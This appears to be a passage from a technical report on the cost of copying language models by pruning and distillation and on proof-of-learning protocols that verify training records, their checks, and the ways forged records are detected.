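| Retraining after structured pruning | 4.5 billion | 50 billion | 1.35 × 10²¹ |
| Same shape from a random start | 4.5 billion | 250 billion | 6.75 × 10²¹ |

Retraining the pruned model takes about 0.19% as much computation as Meta's training, but 14% as much as training the parent model that Xu and colleagues made themselves. The percentage falls as the original's training gets longer. If the copier sets half the weights to zero without changing the model's shape, and the hardware can't skip zeros, retraining has to use all eight billion weights and takes 0.33% as much computation as Meta's training instead of 0.19%.

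Pruning and training from a random start both used 250 billion tokens. By this estimate, training the large parent and retraining the pruned model took 10.95 × 10²¹ operations, 62% more than training the small network from a random start. With the same computation, the small network could have trained on about 406 billion tokens.

Xu and colleagues didn't run that exact comparison, but they trained the structured networks from random weights on 500 billion tokens, which takes 23% more computation than training the parent model and pruning it. FLAP's network reached 66.9% and Sheared LLaMA's 67.0%, compared with 66.5% and 65.9% for the pruned versions. So the two structured methods that stayed ahead at equal token counts probably have little or no advantage at equal computation.

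Sparse models trained on the same number of tokens use the same amount of computation on these chips, because zeros take as long to process as other weights. Each approach therefore takes about 12 × 10²¹ operations. Someone who only wants a good small model can train a network with narrower layers instead of a sparse one from scratch. The narrower network reached 67.5% from a random start with 6.75 × 10²¹ operations, only 0.6 points below the best sparse model.

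### Learning from the original during retraining

Xu and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary text. Commercial developers usually add distillation, with the unpruned original as the teacher. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimQwen*, tested this on Qwen3-Next, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba with 80 billion weights, of which it uses 3.8 billion for each token. They removed 12 of its 48 layers, narrowed the rest and merged its 512 subnetworks per layer into 256. The resulting model had 23 billion weights and used 2.0 billion per token. They compared different ways of training it on 120 billion tokens:

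| Starting weights | Learns from | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | text and teacher | 61.7 |
| Pruned | text only | 70.0 |
| Pruned | text and teacher | 73.5 |
| Unpruned original, for comparison | | 82.7 |

With the same teacher, the model that started from pruned weights scored 11.8 points higher than the one that started from random weights. Even without the teacher, the pruned model beat the random-start model that had one, so the inherited weights helped more than distillation in this experiment. The best version still reached only 89% of the original's score. Tang and colleagues didn't train the small model from scratch on as many tokens as the original had seen, so the result shows how much pruning helps on a limited training budget, but not whether longer training could replace the inherited weights.

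Distillation takes more computation because the teacher also processes the training text. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the estimate counts only the weights used for each token. Training the small model on 120 billion tokens takes 1.44 × 10²¹ operations, and running the teacher on the same tokens takes another 0.91 × 10²¹, adding 63%.

Retraining on 400 billion tokens instead of 120 billion raised the MMLU score from 75.7 to 75.9 and the score on school mathematics problems from 83.2 to 85.2. When Tang and colleagues pruned in two stages with the same total of 400 billion tokens, their chosen version scored 77.4 on MMLU.

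The amount of retraining a copy needs depends on which abilities it should keep. Tang and colleagues removed the last four layers of a smaller, 24-layer model. Its mathematics score fell from 82.4 to 2.1, but its MMLU score fell only from 75.6 to 73.9, so someone who tested only those multiple-choice questions would have seen no reason to retrain it. After 120 billion tokens of distillation, the mathematics score had recovered to 77.9, while the MMLU score had fallen slightly further, to 73.0.

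Models that reason at length seem especially hard to repair. In *RECAL*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the weights of Qwen3-8B. They then trained the pruned model on the original's answers, and then on its own answers with the original's probabilities as the target. After this recovery training, the best of four existing pruning methods gave an average score of 35.5% on six tests of mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. A new method that puts more emphasis on badly damaged predictions gave 38.7%, compared with 51.3% for the original model. On competition mathematics, the new method reached 48.5% and the original 61.4%.

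These models had a smaller share of their weights removed than those in Xu and colleagues' main comparison, yet they still scored much further below their original model. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests were harder and the original model was much better trained than Xu and colleagues'. But they suggest that the low percentages for brief retraining can't be used to estimate how much training it takes to match a modern reasoning model.

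### The copier's own cost and the total cost

Practical recipes often involve more than pruning once and retraining once. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applied the Minitron method to Llama-3.1-8B and produced two models with about four billion weights each, one with half the layers and one with narrower layers. NVIDIA didn't have Meta's training data, so it first trained the teacher a little further on the distillation data. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, counts about 100 billion tokens for this step and 94 billion for the distillation, and estimates that the whole process takes 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 GPUs.

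By the 6ND rule, adapting the teacher takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, training the smaller model 2.5 × 10²¹, and running the teacher during distillation 1.5 × 10²¹. The total is about 1.2% of the computation used to train Llama-3.1-8B, more than six times the 0.19% for retraining alone.

Finding a good shape for the smaller model can require extra training runs. The earlier Minitron methods pruned and briefly distilled several candidates before choosing one for the final training. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) avoids this by training nested models with 6, 9 and 12 billion weights in a single run, and reports using about a seventh as many tokens as the previous method. In *Star Elastic* (2026), one run on 160 billion tokens produces versions with 12, 23 and 30 billion weights. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes pruning a large model in stages during one pass through the training data,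 producing a smaller model at each stage.

Pruning can also involve training that isn't included in the count of retraining tokens. Sheared LLaMA, an earlier recipe for small language models, adjusts the masks and weights together, with a penalty that pushes the network towards a chosen shape. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it had the highest accuracy of the structured methods immediately after pruning (63.3%), probably in part because its weights had already started to adapt.

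All these figures leave out the training of the original. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the first Minitron paper, gives enough detail to separate the two costs. It concerns the Nemotron-4 family, whose models have 15, 8 and 4 billion weights. One training step takes 4.4, 2.5 and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations respectively. Pruning the largest model reduced the tokens needed for each smaller one by a factor of 40, so the saving for the family is

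$$\frac{4.4+2.5+1.2}{4.4+2.5/40+1.2/40}\approx 1.8$$

The 8-billion model takes 2.5% as much computation this way as it would from scratch, and 1.4% as much as its parent. But the whole family still takes 55% as much as it would from scratch, because almost all the remaining computation goes into training the parent. A developer who wanted only the 8-billion model and had no parent would use 1.8 times as much computation by training the large model first as by training the 8-billion model from scratch. These figures leave out the computation used to run the teacher during distillation. Including it would raise the 8-billion model's computation by more than half and the family's total by less than 2%.

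Someone who downloads or steals the parent model only has to do the small part of the computation, C_A. The definition of a dishonest spoof compares C_A with C_T, the computation the original trainer used. Fine-pruning can therefore meet the definition easily, even when training the parent and pruning it took more computation in total than training the small model directly would have. The total computation that produced the model's abilities is C_T + C_A, and the rules on declaring training compute need to specify which of these amounts a developer must report.

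## Checking a training record: the starting weights and the recorded steps

Pruning and briefly retraining a model can take less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, so having a working model is no evidence that its owner trained it. Under proof-of-learning, a scheme by Jia and colleagues, an owner who claims to have trained a model must provide a training record that leads from random starting weights to the finished model.

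### What the prover saves

During training, the prover records:

- the weights, as a checkpoint every k steps
- the indices of the training examples in every batch
- a fingerprint of those examples, which is a short code that changes if the data change
- the settings, such as the architecture, the loss function, the learning rate and the method of drawing the starting weights

The training stays the same. Afterwards the prover signs the encrypted record and publishes it with a timestamp, so somebody who copies the published file can't claim to have published it first.

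The training data can stay private until there is a dispute. The prover then shows the verifier the examples the check requires, and the verifier compares them with the published fingerprints. This prevents the prover from inventing a dataset later to fit a false record.

### Re-running the largest updates

The verifier works through the record one epoch at a time:

1. Measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next.
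2. Select the Q largest of these updates.
3. For each one, load the checkpoint at its beginning, check the fingerprints of the data, and repeat the k training steps with the recorded batches and settings.
4. Compare the resulting weights W′ with the recorded weights W. Reject the record if the distance between them exceeds a tolerance δ:

$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k})>\delta$$

Suppose a training record shows a weight changing from 0.50 to 0.48 in one step. The verifier repeats the step and gets 0.4801. The difference of 0.0001 is acceptable if the tolerance is 0.001. If the record had shown 0.30 instead of 0.48, the verifier would still have got 0.4801, and the difference of about 0.18 would have far exceeded the tolerance.

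Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because genuine updates tend to be small. A forger who skips most of the training has to move between distant sets of weights in few steps, and the resulting errors are easiest to see in large updates.

The interval k affects both parties. A short interval takes more storage, and a long one makes each check longer. The following figures are for the ResNet-20 that the team trained for 78,000 steps, assuming about 270,000 weights, four bytes per weight and one re-run update per epoch:

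| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps the verifier repeats | Share of the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.26% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 7,800 | 10% |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

Jia and colleagues point out that many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, so a record that uses those checkpoints needs no extra storage for weights. But each epoch then contains only one recorded update, and a verifier who re-runs that update for every epoch repeats the entire training.

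Saving the weights with half as many digits halves the storage. Replacing each checkpoint with a hash, a short code like the data fingerprint, would save far more. But the verifier's weights never exactly match the recorded ones, and even a tiny difference produces an entirely different hash, so the verifier couldn't tell a rounding error from a false record.

The check also reveals much of a private dataset. For a dataset D, S steps per epoch and E epochs, the expected number of examples the verifier sees is

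$$|D|\left[1-\left(1-\frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}\right]$$

Taking one step from each of the 200 epochs covers about 40% of the 50,000 pictures, and taking 39 from each covers practically all of them.

### Why the verifier repeats short stretches

A simpler check would be to repeat the whole training from the recorded start and compare the final weights. This fails because of the hardware and software noise described in the first section, which left the repeated ResNet-20 almost as far from the first run as an unrelated model. Single steps are much easier to reproduce. The errors that Jia and colleagues measured are percentages of the distance between two independently trained models:

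| What they repeated | Error |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.1% |
| The whole training | 95.5% |
| The whole training, with deterministic operations | 56.9% |

Parallel chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Jia and colleagues represent such effects by a random term z in every step:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\nabla\hat L_t+z_t$$

They prove that under this model the entropy of the training process grows in proportion to the number of steps. Entropy is a logarithmic measure of uncertainty, so the number of paths that training could take grows exponentially.

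Training also seems to amplify the noise. The sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so 78,000 errors of 0.1% would add up to about 28%, but the measured error is more than three times as large.

Deterministic operations, which force the software to calculate in a fixed way, reduced the error for ResNet-20 but slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The team also trained ResNet-50, a larger network, on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), and there deterministic operations didn't reduce the error. Restarting from a recorded checkpoint in every epoch worked better on ResNet-20 because the errors had less time to build up.

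The tolerance must be larger than the errors of honest re-runs and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. The right value depends on the hardware, the network, the data, the settings and the interval k, so the verifier has to determine it before checking. Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few training updates, and also consider letting the law set acceptable ranges.

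For single steps of ResNet-20, false records have much larger errors than honest ones. When the researchers constructed a 50-step record by running training backwards from a finished model, its error was 4.8%, nearly fifty times that of an honest step.

The margin can be much narrower. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, re-ran stretches of 50 steps on small networks and divided the error by the distance the weights had moved in that stretch. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own training run. For a network that classified pictures of cats and dogs, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs. At 0.84, the verifier would accept an error of up to 84% of the distance the weights had moved. The verifier still rejected about 3% of honest records for this network, because a tolerance based on one training run can be too strict for another.

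### Testing whether the starting weights are random

Correct steps establish little if they begin at somebody else's finished model. The verifier therefore also applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the starting weights. The version that Massey (1951) describes in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit* compares a set of N numbers with a stated distribution:

$$D=\max_x\,\lvert S_N(x)-F_0(x)\rvert$$

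S_N(x) is the share of the numbers that are at most x, and F₀(x) is the share the stated distribution predicts. If a quarter of a layer's weights are negative but the stated distribution predicts half, D is at least 0.25.

Some gap is normal, since a random sample never matches its distribution exactly. For a sample of N numbers, where N is more than 35, Massey gives a threshold of 1.63/√N, which the gap for a genuine sample exceeds only 1% of the time. The threshold is 0.0163 for a layer of 10,000 weights and 0.0815 for a layer of 400, so the test is more sensitive for large layers.

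Massey also gives a lower limit on the chance of detecting a wrong distribution. If the largest gap between the true and stated distributions is 0.03, a test on 10,000 weights detects it at least 99.7% of the time.

These thresholds are valid only if somebody specifies the whole distribution, including its spread, without using the numbers being tested. Jia and colleagues therefore require the prover to choose an initialization method from a public list. The method and the layer's size then determine the distribution. Without this rule, a prover could describe any weights as random draws from a distribution chosen to match them.

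The verifier tests every layer separately and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the weights really came from the stated distribution. A p-value below 0.01 in any layer is grounds for rejecting the record. But if a network has 20 layers, a genuinely random start fails in at least one of them with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

Jia and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple tests when the layers' starting weights are not independent, but by this calculation independent layers need one too. Dividing the 1% level by 20 keeps the total risk for the network at about 1%. This raises the threshold for a layer of 10,000 weights only from 0.0163 to 0.0204, so the test loses little sensitivity.

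The researchers measured how soon the test detects training:

| Network | Updates before the test detected training | Accuracy at that point | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 on average (± 3.9) | 10.5% | 10% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1 in every trial | 1.1% | 1% |

Both networks failed the test before they had learned anything useful. ResNet-20 failed after seven updates, which is less than 0.01% of its training. ResNet-50 failed after one, perhaps partly because its largest layers have more than two million weights each, compared with about 37,000 in ResNet-20's.

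### What zeros do to the test

Sparsification causes a much larger gap than a few training steps. Take a layer of 10,000 random weights, half negative and half positive, and set 5,000 of them to zero, taking equally many from each side:

| Value | Predicted share at or below it | Share in the pruned layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below zero | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Zero | 50% | 75% | 0.25 |

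The gap of 0.25 is about 15 times the 1% threshold. Removing more weights from one side doesn't shrink the gap. If all the removed weights were positive, the share below zero would stay at 50%, but the share at or below zero would rise to 100%, making the gap 0.5.

Zeroing a fraction s of a layer's weights makes the layer's curve jump by s at zero. The predicted curve is continuous, so the two must differ by at least s/2 on one side of zero. In a layer of 10,000 weights, zeroing about 3.3% is enough to guarantee failure.

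The verifier could notice this by counting the zeros, without a statistical test, because random draws from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution are almost never exactly zero.

### The chain of trust for pretrained starts

Many developers start with the weights of a model already trained on a large general dataset and train it further for a narrower task. These starting weights would fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even though the developers have done nothing wrong.

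If training started from a pretrained model, the prover must supply a second proof-of-learning for the starting weights. If that pretrained model was itself built on another, the prover needs a third proof, and so on back to random starting weights. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The verifier keeps a list of accepted proofs, so it has to check a model only once, even if many developers build on it.

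A longer honest chain is less likely to be accepted, because its chance of acceptance is the product of the chances for its records. If each record has a 99% chance of acceptance, a chain of ten has a 90% chance. If each has a 95% chance, the chain's chance falls to 60%.

The rule can also exclude honest developers. Someone who openly prunes a public model can't complete the chain if that model's developer never published a training record. The verifier may believe the account of where the weights came from, but can't check how the original developer trained them.

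### A fine-pruned model under these checks

A record of fine-pruning starts from the original model's final weights. The test detects training in ResNet-20 after about seven updates, so it should easily detect it after 78,000. If the removed units remain in the file as zeros, the record is even more certain to fail.

This makes the 2021 claim about fine-pruning very plausible, although Jia and colleagues ran no dedicated experiment on fine-pruning or sparsification. The chain of trust doesn't help the prover either, because it requires a proof for the original model.

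The recorded steps provide another check if the record covers the moment of pruning. Setting weights to zero is not a step of gradient descent, so a verifier who loads the unpruned checkpoint and repeats the recorded training step will get different weights from those in the record. Pruning would also probably rank among the largest updates. In a layer whose weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, removing the half closest to zero moves the layer by about 27% of its distance from the all-zero point.

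Jia and colleagues did test a more elaborate forgery, made by joining two genuine records. They produced one by fine-tuning a finished model for one epoch, and the other by training an unrelated network of the same architecture from random weights. The joined record starts from those random weights, and every step is genuine except the one at the join, where the weights change from the unrelated network's to the finished model's.

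This step was much larger than any genuine update. It was about as large as the distance between two independently trained models, as expected, since the networks before and after it were unrelated. Training the unrelated network for longer didn't close the gap. A verifier could detect the forgery by re-running only the largest update in each epoch, 200 steps in total. Re-running 200 randomly chosen steps would have given only a 1 in 390 chance of including the step that joined the two networks.

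Pruning the finished model as well would probably make little difference. If the two networks are unrelated and their weights have the same bell-shaped distribution, setting the smaller half of the finished model's weights to zero reduces the distance between the networks by only about 2%.

Jia and colleagues also suggest re-running more of the large updates, along with some chosen at random, and measuring the model's accuracy at intervals. A sudden jump in accuracy from the level of a barely trained network to that of a finished one would be suspicious, even without comparing weights.

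### Lottery tickets and the origin of the mask

The claim about sparsification is harder to assess if it refers to lottery tickets, because a ticket's training record doesn't begin at a finished model. Jia and colleagues didn't test tickets or discuss pruning masks, so the following analysis is an inference from their rules and from experiments on tickets.

If the ticket's file has the full network's shape, with zeros in place of the removed weights, the zeros cause the file to fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Describing the ticket as a sparse architecture without the removed weights limits the test to the weights that remain.

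Frankle and Carbin examined the starting values of the weights that survived pruning in Lenet. When they trained the network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, these values formed two peaks in every layer, one on each side of zero. Weights that started small tended to stay small, so pruning removed them. When they trained the network with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, two layers had the same two peaks, but the first hidden layer kept its original distribution.

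Two extreme cases show what the test would detect. Take a layer of 10,000 bell-shaped initial weights and a mask that keeps the half with the largest values after training:

- If these are exactly the weights that were largest at the start, the gap is 0.25. The threshold for the 5,000 remaining weights is 0.023, so the layer fails clearly.
- If the final sizes have no relation to the initial ones, the remaining weights look like an ordinary random sample. At the 1% level, the layer passes 99% of the time.

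Both masks come from a finished model, but the test detects only one. It can also reject a mask that contains no information from training, because removing the smallest weights before any training gives the same gap of 0.25 as the first case. Frankle and Carbin found that networks pruned this way did even worse than tickets with new random weights.

In another experiment, they kept a ticket's mask but drew new starting values from the two-peaked distribution of the ticket's own starting values. This worked little better than drawing them from the original distribution, so the distribution is a poor guide to what makes a ticket valuable. The advantage came from having particular values in particular positions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores positions, so anybody could shuffle the weights within a layer without changing its result.

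The test is more useful for rewound tickets. In the rewinding experiments, a pruned ResNet-20 matched the full network only when it started from about step 500 or later, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects training after about seven updates. The two experiments' settings differ somewhat, but the gap is wide enough that a rewound ticket should fail the test. The prover would then need a proof for the steps before the checkpoint.

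Retrained tickets are close to the pruned network, which suggests that a ticket's mask carries information from a finished model. A ticket that starts from step 0 can therefore carry this information even though its starting weights look random and its training steps are genuine. Neither check examines where the mask came from.

The protocol does cover this case, because it requires every algorithm in the record to come from a list of accepted algorithms or have its own proof-of-learning. Jia and colleagues argue similarly that the verifier should reject a training run whose loss function pulls the weights towards the original model's final weights. That loss function depends on weights that neither pass the test of randomness nor have a proof of their own. A mask made from those final weights depends on them in the same way, although it records only one bit per weight instead of the full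 value.

Under this rule, the prover would have to explain how they obtained the mask. A mask drawn at random by a published procedure needs no earlier training, but one from iterative magnitude pruning needs a record of the whole search, which for the ResNet-20 in the previous section means eleven training runs instead of one. The paper's verification algorithm has no step that examines a mask, so the verifier has to demand this evidence separately. The list of accepted algorithms also has to be specific, because an entry that allowed "sparse training" in general would let in any mask, whatever its origin.

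A training record that hides the mask's origin would hardly exaggerate the prover's computation, because retraining a ticket from its initial weights takes about as many steps as the original training. It would be much more misleading in an ownership dispute, where the prover might claim to have developed the model independently.

### Limits of a valid record

The researchers state that a proof-of-learning cannot connect a model to its surrogate, a model trained to imitate it. The owner can prove that they trained the original and published the record by a certain date. This helps if the surrogate's owner falsely claims the original as their own, but it doesn't show that the surrogate came from the original. The surrogate's owner failing to produce a valid record doesn't show this either, because an honest developer who kept no checkpoints might also be unable to produce one. Showing that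 one model came from the other requires comparing the two models.

Passing the check also doesn't prove that the training took place. Nguyen and colleagues note that later work has shown the original scheme can accept false records that take less computation to make than honest training. A clear failure is still strong evidence against a record. Some later protocols don't need to judge the starting weights by their distribution. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), for example, proposes a protocol in which the verifier has the exact starting state.

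## Fixing the data, the random seed and the computation in advance

In the original proof-of-learning scheme, the prover chooses the starting weights and the order of the data, and the verifier accepts small differences when repeating a step. Later work showed that forgers can exploit each of these freedoms. Newer protocols remove them by fixing the choices before training or by making the computation exact.

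The following example shows what the newer protocols would establish about a derived model. A developer downloads a trained model, sets half its weights to zero and retrains the rest for 1,000 steps. The developer keeps a complete and truthful record of this work (the "pruning record") but has no record or other evidence of how the downloaded model was trained.

### A seed that depends on the data

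Choi and colleagues call their goal proof-of-training-data. The prover must convince the verifier that a stated dataset produced the final weights. This requires that the recorded checkpoints came from training on that dataset, and that the prover can't find a second dataset on which training would produce the same weights.

Software generates its "random" numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In this protocol the prover calculates the seed from the training data:

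$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_n)\circ r\big)$$

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and ∘ joins the codes end to end. The prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so they can repeat an experiment with different seeds. Public generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data.

Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and with it every starting weight and the order of the training examples. The prover therefore has to fix the dataset before training, and can't choose convenient starting weights or arrange the examples to steer the weights. The verifier recalculates the seed and compares the starting weights number by number, so it doesn't need a statistical test of randomness.

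A prover might still try many seeds in the hope that one leads to somebody else's trained weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary networks, because swapping units gives an enormous number of equally good solutions and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument assumes, without proof, that these solutions lie far apart. It fails for linear models, where training ends near the same weights from any start.

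The pruning record fails this check immediately, since neither the zeros nor the trained values match the numbers generated from the seed. For a lottery ticket that starts from initial weights, the check is also stricter than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, because it compares each remaining weight with the number generated for its position. But the seed doesn't determine the ticket's mask, so the verifier still needs a record of the search that produced the mask.

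### Traces of recently seen data

The second part of the protocol tests whether a checkpoint really came from training on the data listed for it. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to what they have just seen. They measure this for an example d and weights W as

$$\mathcal M(d,W)=\mathbb E_{d'\in D_v}\big[L(d',W)\big]-L(d,W)$$

where L is the loss and D_v is a set of examples held out from training. Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.30 at some checkpoint, and the loss on a passage from the latest stretch of training is 3.22. The passage then scores 0.08. If it scored −0.02 at the previous checkpoint, its score has jumped by 0.10. The score is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model sees a passage, then declines.

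To test the order of the data, the verifier takes examples listed for one stretch of training and counts how many have a larger jump than the median training example. If the listed order is wrong, about half should, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

A related calculation gives an upper limit on the share of the listed data that the prover could have skipped. It uses a cutoff chosen so that 10% of held-out examples have jumps below it. Suppose only 1% of the examples that the model really trained on have jumps below this cutoff. If the prover skipped half the listed examples, about 5.5% of the list would fall below it, the average of 10% and 1%. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives an upper limit of 55% on the skipped share, close to the true 50%.

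The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens. Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and simulated four kinds of false record:

| False record | Overfitting test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two training runs joined together | Traces of earlier data stop abruptly at the join | Large jump in the weights |
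| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | Normal traces missing, even with 1% of the data | |
| Undeclared extra data in one stretch | No difference | Larger change in the weights; re-running gives different weights |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the listed data skipped | Estimated limit separates all three from honest training | Re-running can confirm |

They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The traces were clearer in larger models. In the smallest model, the traces faded towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low, and the limit on skipped data was too loose to be useful.

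These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier calculates four losses for 1% of the examples, and each loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on that example. Re-running suspicious stretches of training takes additional computation.

Choi and colleagues list several gaps in their protocol. It can miss small amounts of undeclared data, so it can't rule out a backdoor or the use of a particular copyrighted text. It can also miss small direct changes to the weights. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training starts. The verifier also needs access to confidential data and weights. The researchers offer the tests as a first proposal, without a proof of security.

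A verifier might skip checking the starting weights, since many honest developers build on existing models. The overfitting test could then provide evidence for the 1,000 retraining steps in the pruning record. However, traces of overfitting might be faint because fine-tuning often uses a low learning rate. None of the experiments involved a pruned model, either. The test also couldn't check the data used to train the downloaded weights, because the verifier can't test examples that nobody has listed. Choi and colleagues treat detecting hidden pretrained weights as a separate aim, and note that a developer might use such weights secretly to conceal data or computation, or to save computation by copying somebody's work.

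### Comparing records without the training data

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, address disputes in which several parties claim the same model. Their forger has the finished model, the training data and full knowledge of the training method, including the seed. Two assumptions limit what the forger can do:

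- Without using the finished model, the forger can't find a cheaper way to train to it than the owner's.
- Finding data that produce a chosen change in the weights takes more computation than carrying out the training step.

Under these assumptions, Chang and colleagues argue, a cheap forgery must either use a training procedure that pulls the weights towards the finished model or contain data that don't fit the task. In both cases the checkpoints carry less information about suitable training data than honest checkpoints do. The verifier looks for this difference in three stages:

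1. Check the format of each record and the starting weights. As in the original scheme, these must be random or have a valid record of their own.
2. Construct a small artificial dataset that reproduces the recorded changes. The verifier trains from a recorded checkpoint on artificial images, measures the distance to a later checkpoint, and adjusts the images to reduce it.
3. Train new networks on the artificial images and measure their accuracy on real test images. The record whose images give the highest average accuracy wins.

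The second and third stages don't require the prover's data, which may be private. Chang and colleagues tested three image classifiers on two datasets, each time comparing an honest record with seven forged ones. With the largest artificial datasets, of 500 or 1,000 images, the honest record's accuracy was always higher, at between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With too few images, a forgery could score higher than the honest record, and in one test with 100 images the best forgery scored almost twice as high.

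Chang and colleagues say that their implementation still needs a strict security proof. They add that language models pose further problems because of their size and because most methods for constructing artificial data were designed for images.

The pruning record fails in the first stage, because the downloaded model has no record. The later stages probably wouldn't expose it, since its retraining steps and data are genuine. The comparison between rivals doesn't fit this case well either, because the owner of the downloaded model can submit a record that ends in the original weights, while the pruning record ends in different ones. The paper's definition of forgery concerns a false history for one particular finished model, and its experiments don't include pruned or fine-tuned copies.

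### Making cheating unprofitable

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a market in which contractors train models for a reward. They try to make cheating unprofitable, even if it sometimes goes unnoticed. The task specifies the data, settings and starting weights. The seed depends on the contractor's identity and the latest block of a blockchain, a public ledger, so the contractor can't prepare the run in advance.

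The contractor publishes a hash of the weights after each stage of training. The verifier picks some stages at random and repeats them. Each result must match the published hash exactly, which removes the tolerance that some forgeries exploit. Since machines may round differently, Zhao and colleagues suggest high-precision arithmetic with a very small tolerance where necessary.

Suppose training has 1,000 stages and costs M, the reward is 2M, and the verifier checks ten stages. Leave aside competition between contractors and penalties for getting caught. An honest contractor makes a profit of M. One who skips 100 stages passes with a probability of about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the expected profit is

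$$0.35\cdot 2M-0.9M=-0.2M$$

Skipping a single stage passes 99% of the time, but the expected profit is still only 0.98M.

If nobody cheats, a verifier can save work by approving everything without checking it. Under the full protocol, contractors must therefore train some stages with one of two alternative seeds, and verifiers are paid for finding these stages and identifying which seed was used. In tests with small image classifiers, five of six kinds of cheating never succeeded. The sixth, training only some of the stages honestly, succeeded at rates that depended on the settings.

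If a customer supplies the pruned weights and pays for 1,000 steps of retraining, the pruning record passes, which is correct because the customer gets the work they paid for. If the task specifies a random start, the record fails. The verifier doesn't investigate where the customer's weights came from in either case.

The calculation above also holds only if honest work earns the same reward as cheating. A developer who wants to hide banned data, or to claim somebody else's model as their own, can't get that benefit honestly, so the calculation doesn't show that such a developer would lose by cheating.

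### Removing the rounding differences

Exact checks require arithmetic that gives the same result on different machines, but rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Developers can force one type of chip to perform operations in a fixed order, but another type may divide the same calculation differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of chip can have similar accuracy yet give very different predictions. Its solution is to calculate with more digits than necessary, round the results, and record the rounding decisions so that an auditor can follow them.

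*Verde* (2025) criticises this method for assuming that all differences stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. Verde instead uses operations that add numbers in the same order on every machine, and it supports training language models, including the Llama family. *TAO* (2025) describes the slowdown and engineering effort of such methods as non-trivial. It keeps the ordinary operations and sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on mathematical bounds and measured errors.

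With exact arithmetic, the verifier no longer has to decide how much error to accept and can use hashes to check weights. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run would take 2.5 MB, compared with 84 GB for the weights. The prover must still be able to supply the weights at the start of any stretch of training the verifier repeats.

If two parties run the same training and get different results, a referee can find the first step on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range of steps. That takes at most 17 comparisons for 78,000 steps, and the referee then needs to repeat only one step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this works if at least one party is honest.

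Exact arithmetic would leave no doubt that the steps in the pruning record lead from the pruned weights to the final ones, but it would add no evidence about the downloaded model.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing private inputs such as the weights or data. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the private numbers, and then proves that those numbers satisfy the calculation's equations. Checking the proof takes milliseconds to seconds and doesn't require repeating the training.

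Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, with the verifier sending a random challenge in each. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Functions such as exponentials are harder to express as simple equations, so the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Making the proof is slow because ordinary AI chips work with short, approximate numbers, while the proofs use exact integer arithmetic and must cover every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion weights takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and that one chip can do it only because the software handles one layer at a time.

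Training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, it consists of many dependent steps and often involves randomness. The following times come from Xia and colleagues' review, except for Kaizen's, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT*:

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
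| Kaizen | every training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | every step of low-rank fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
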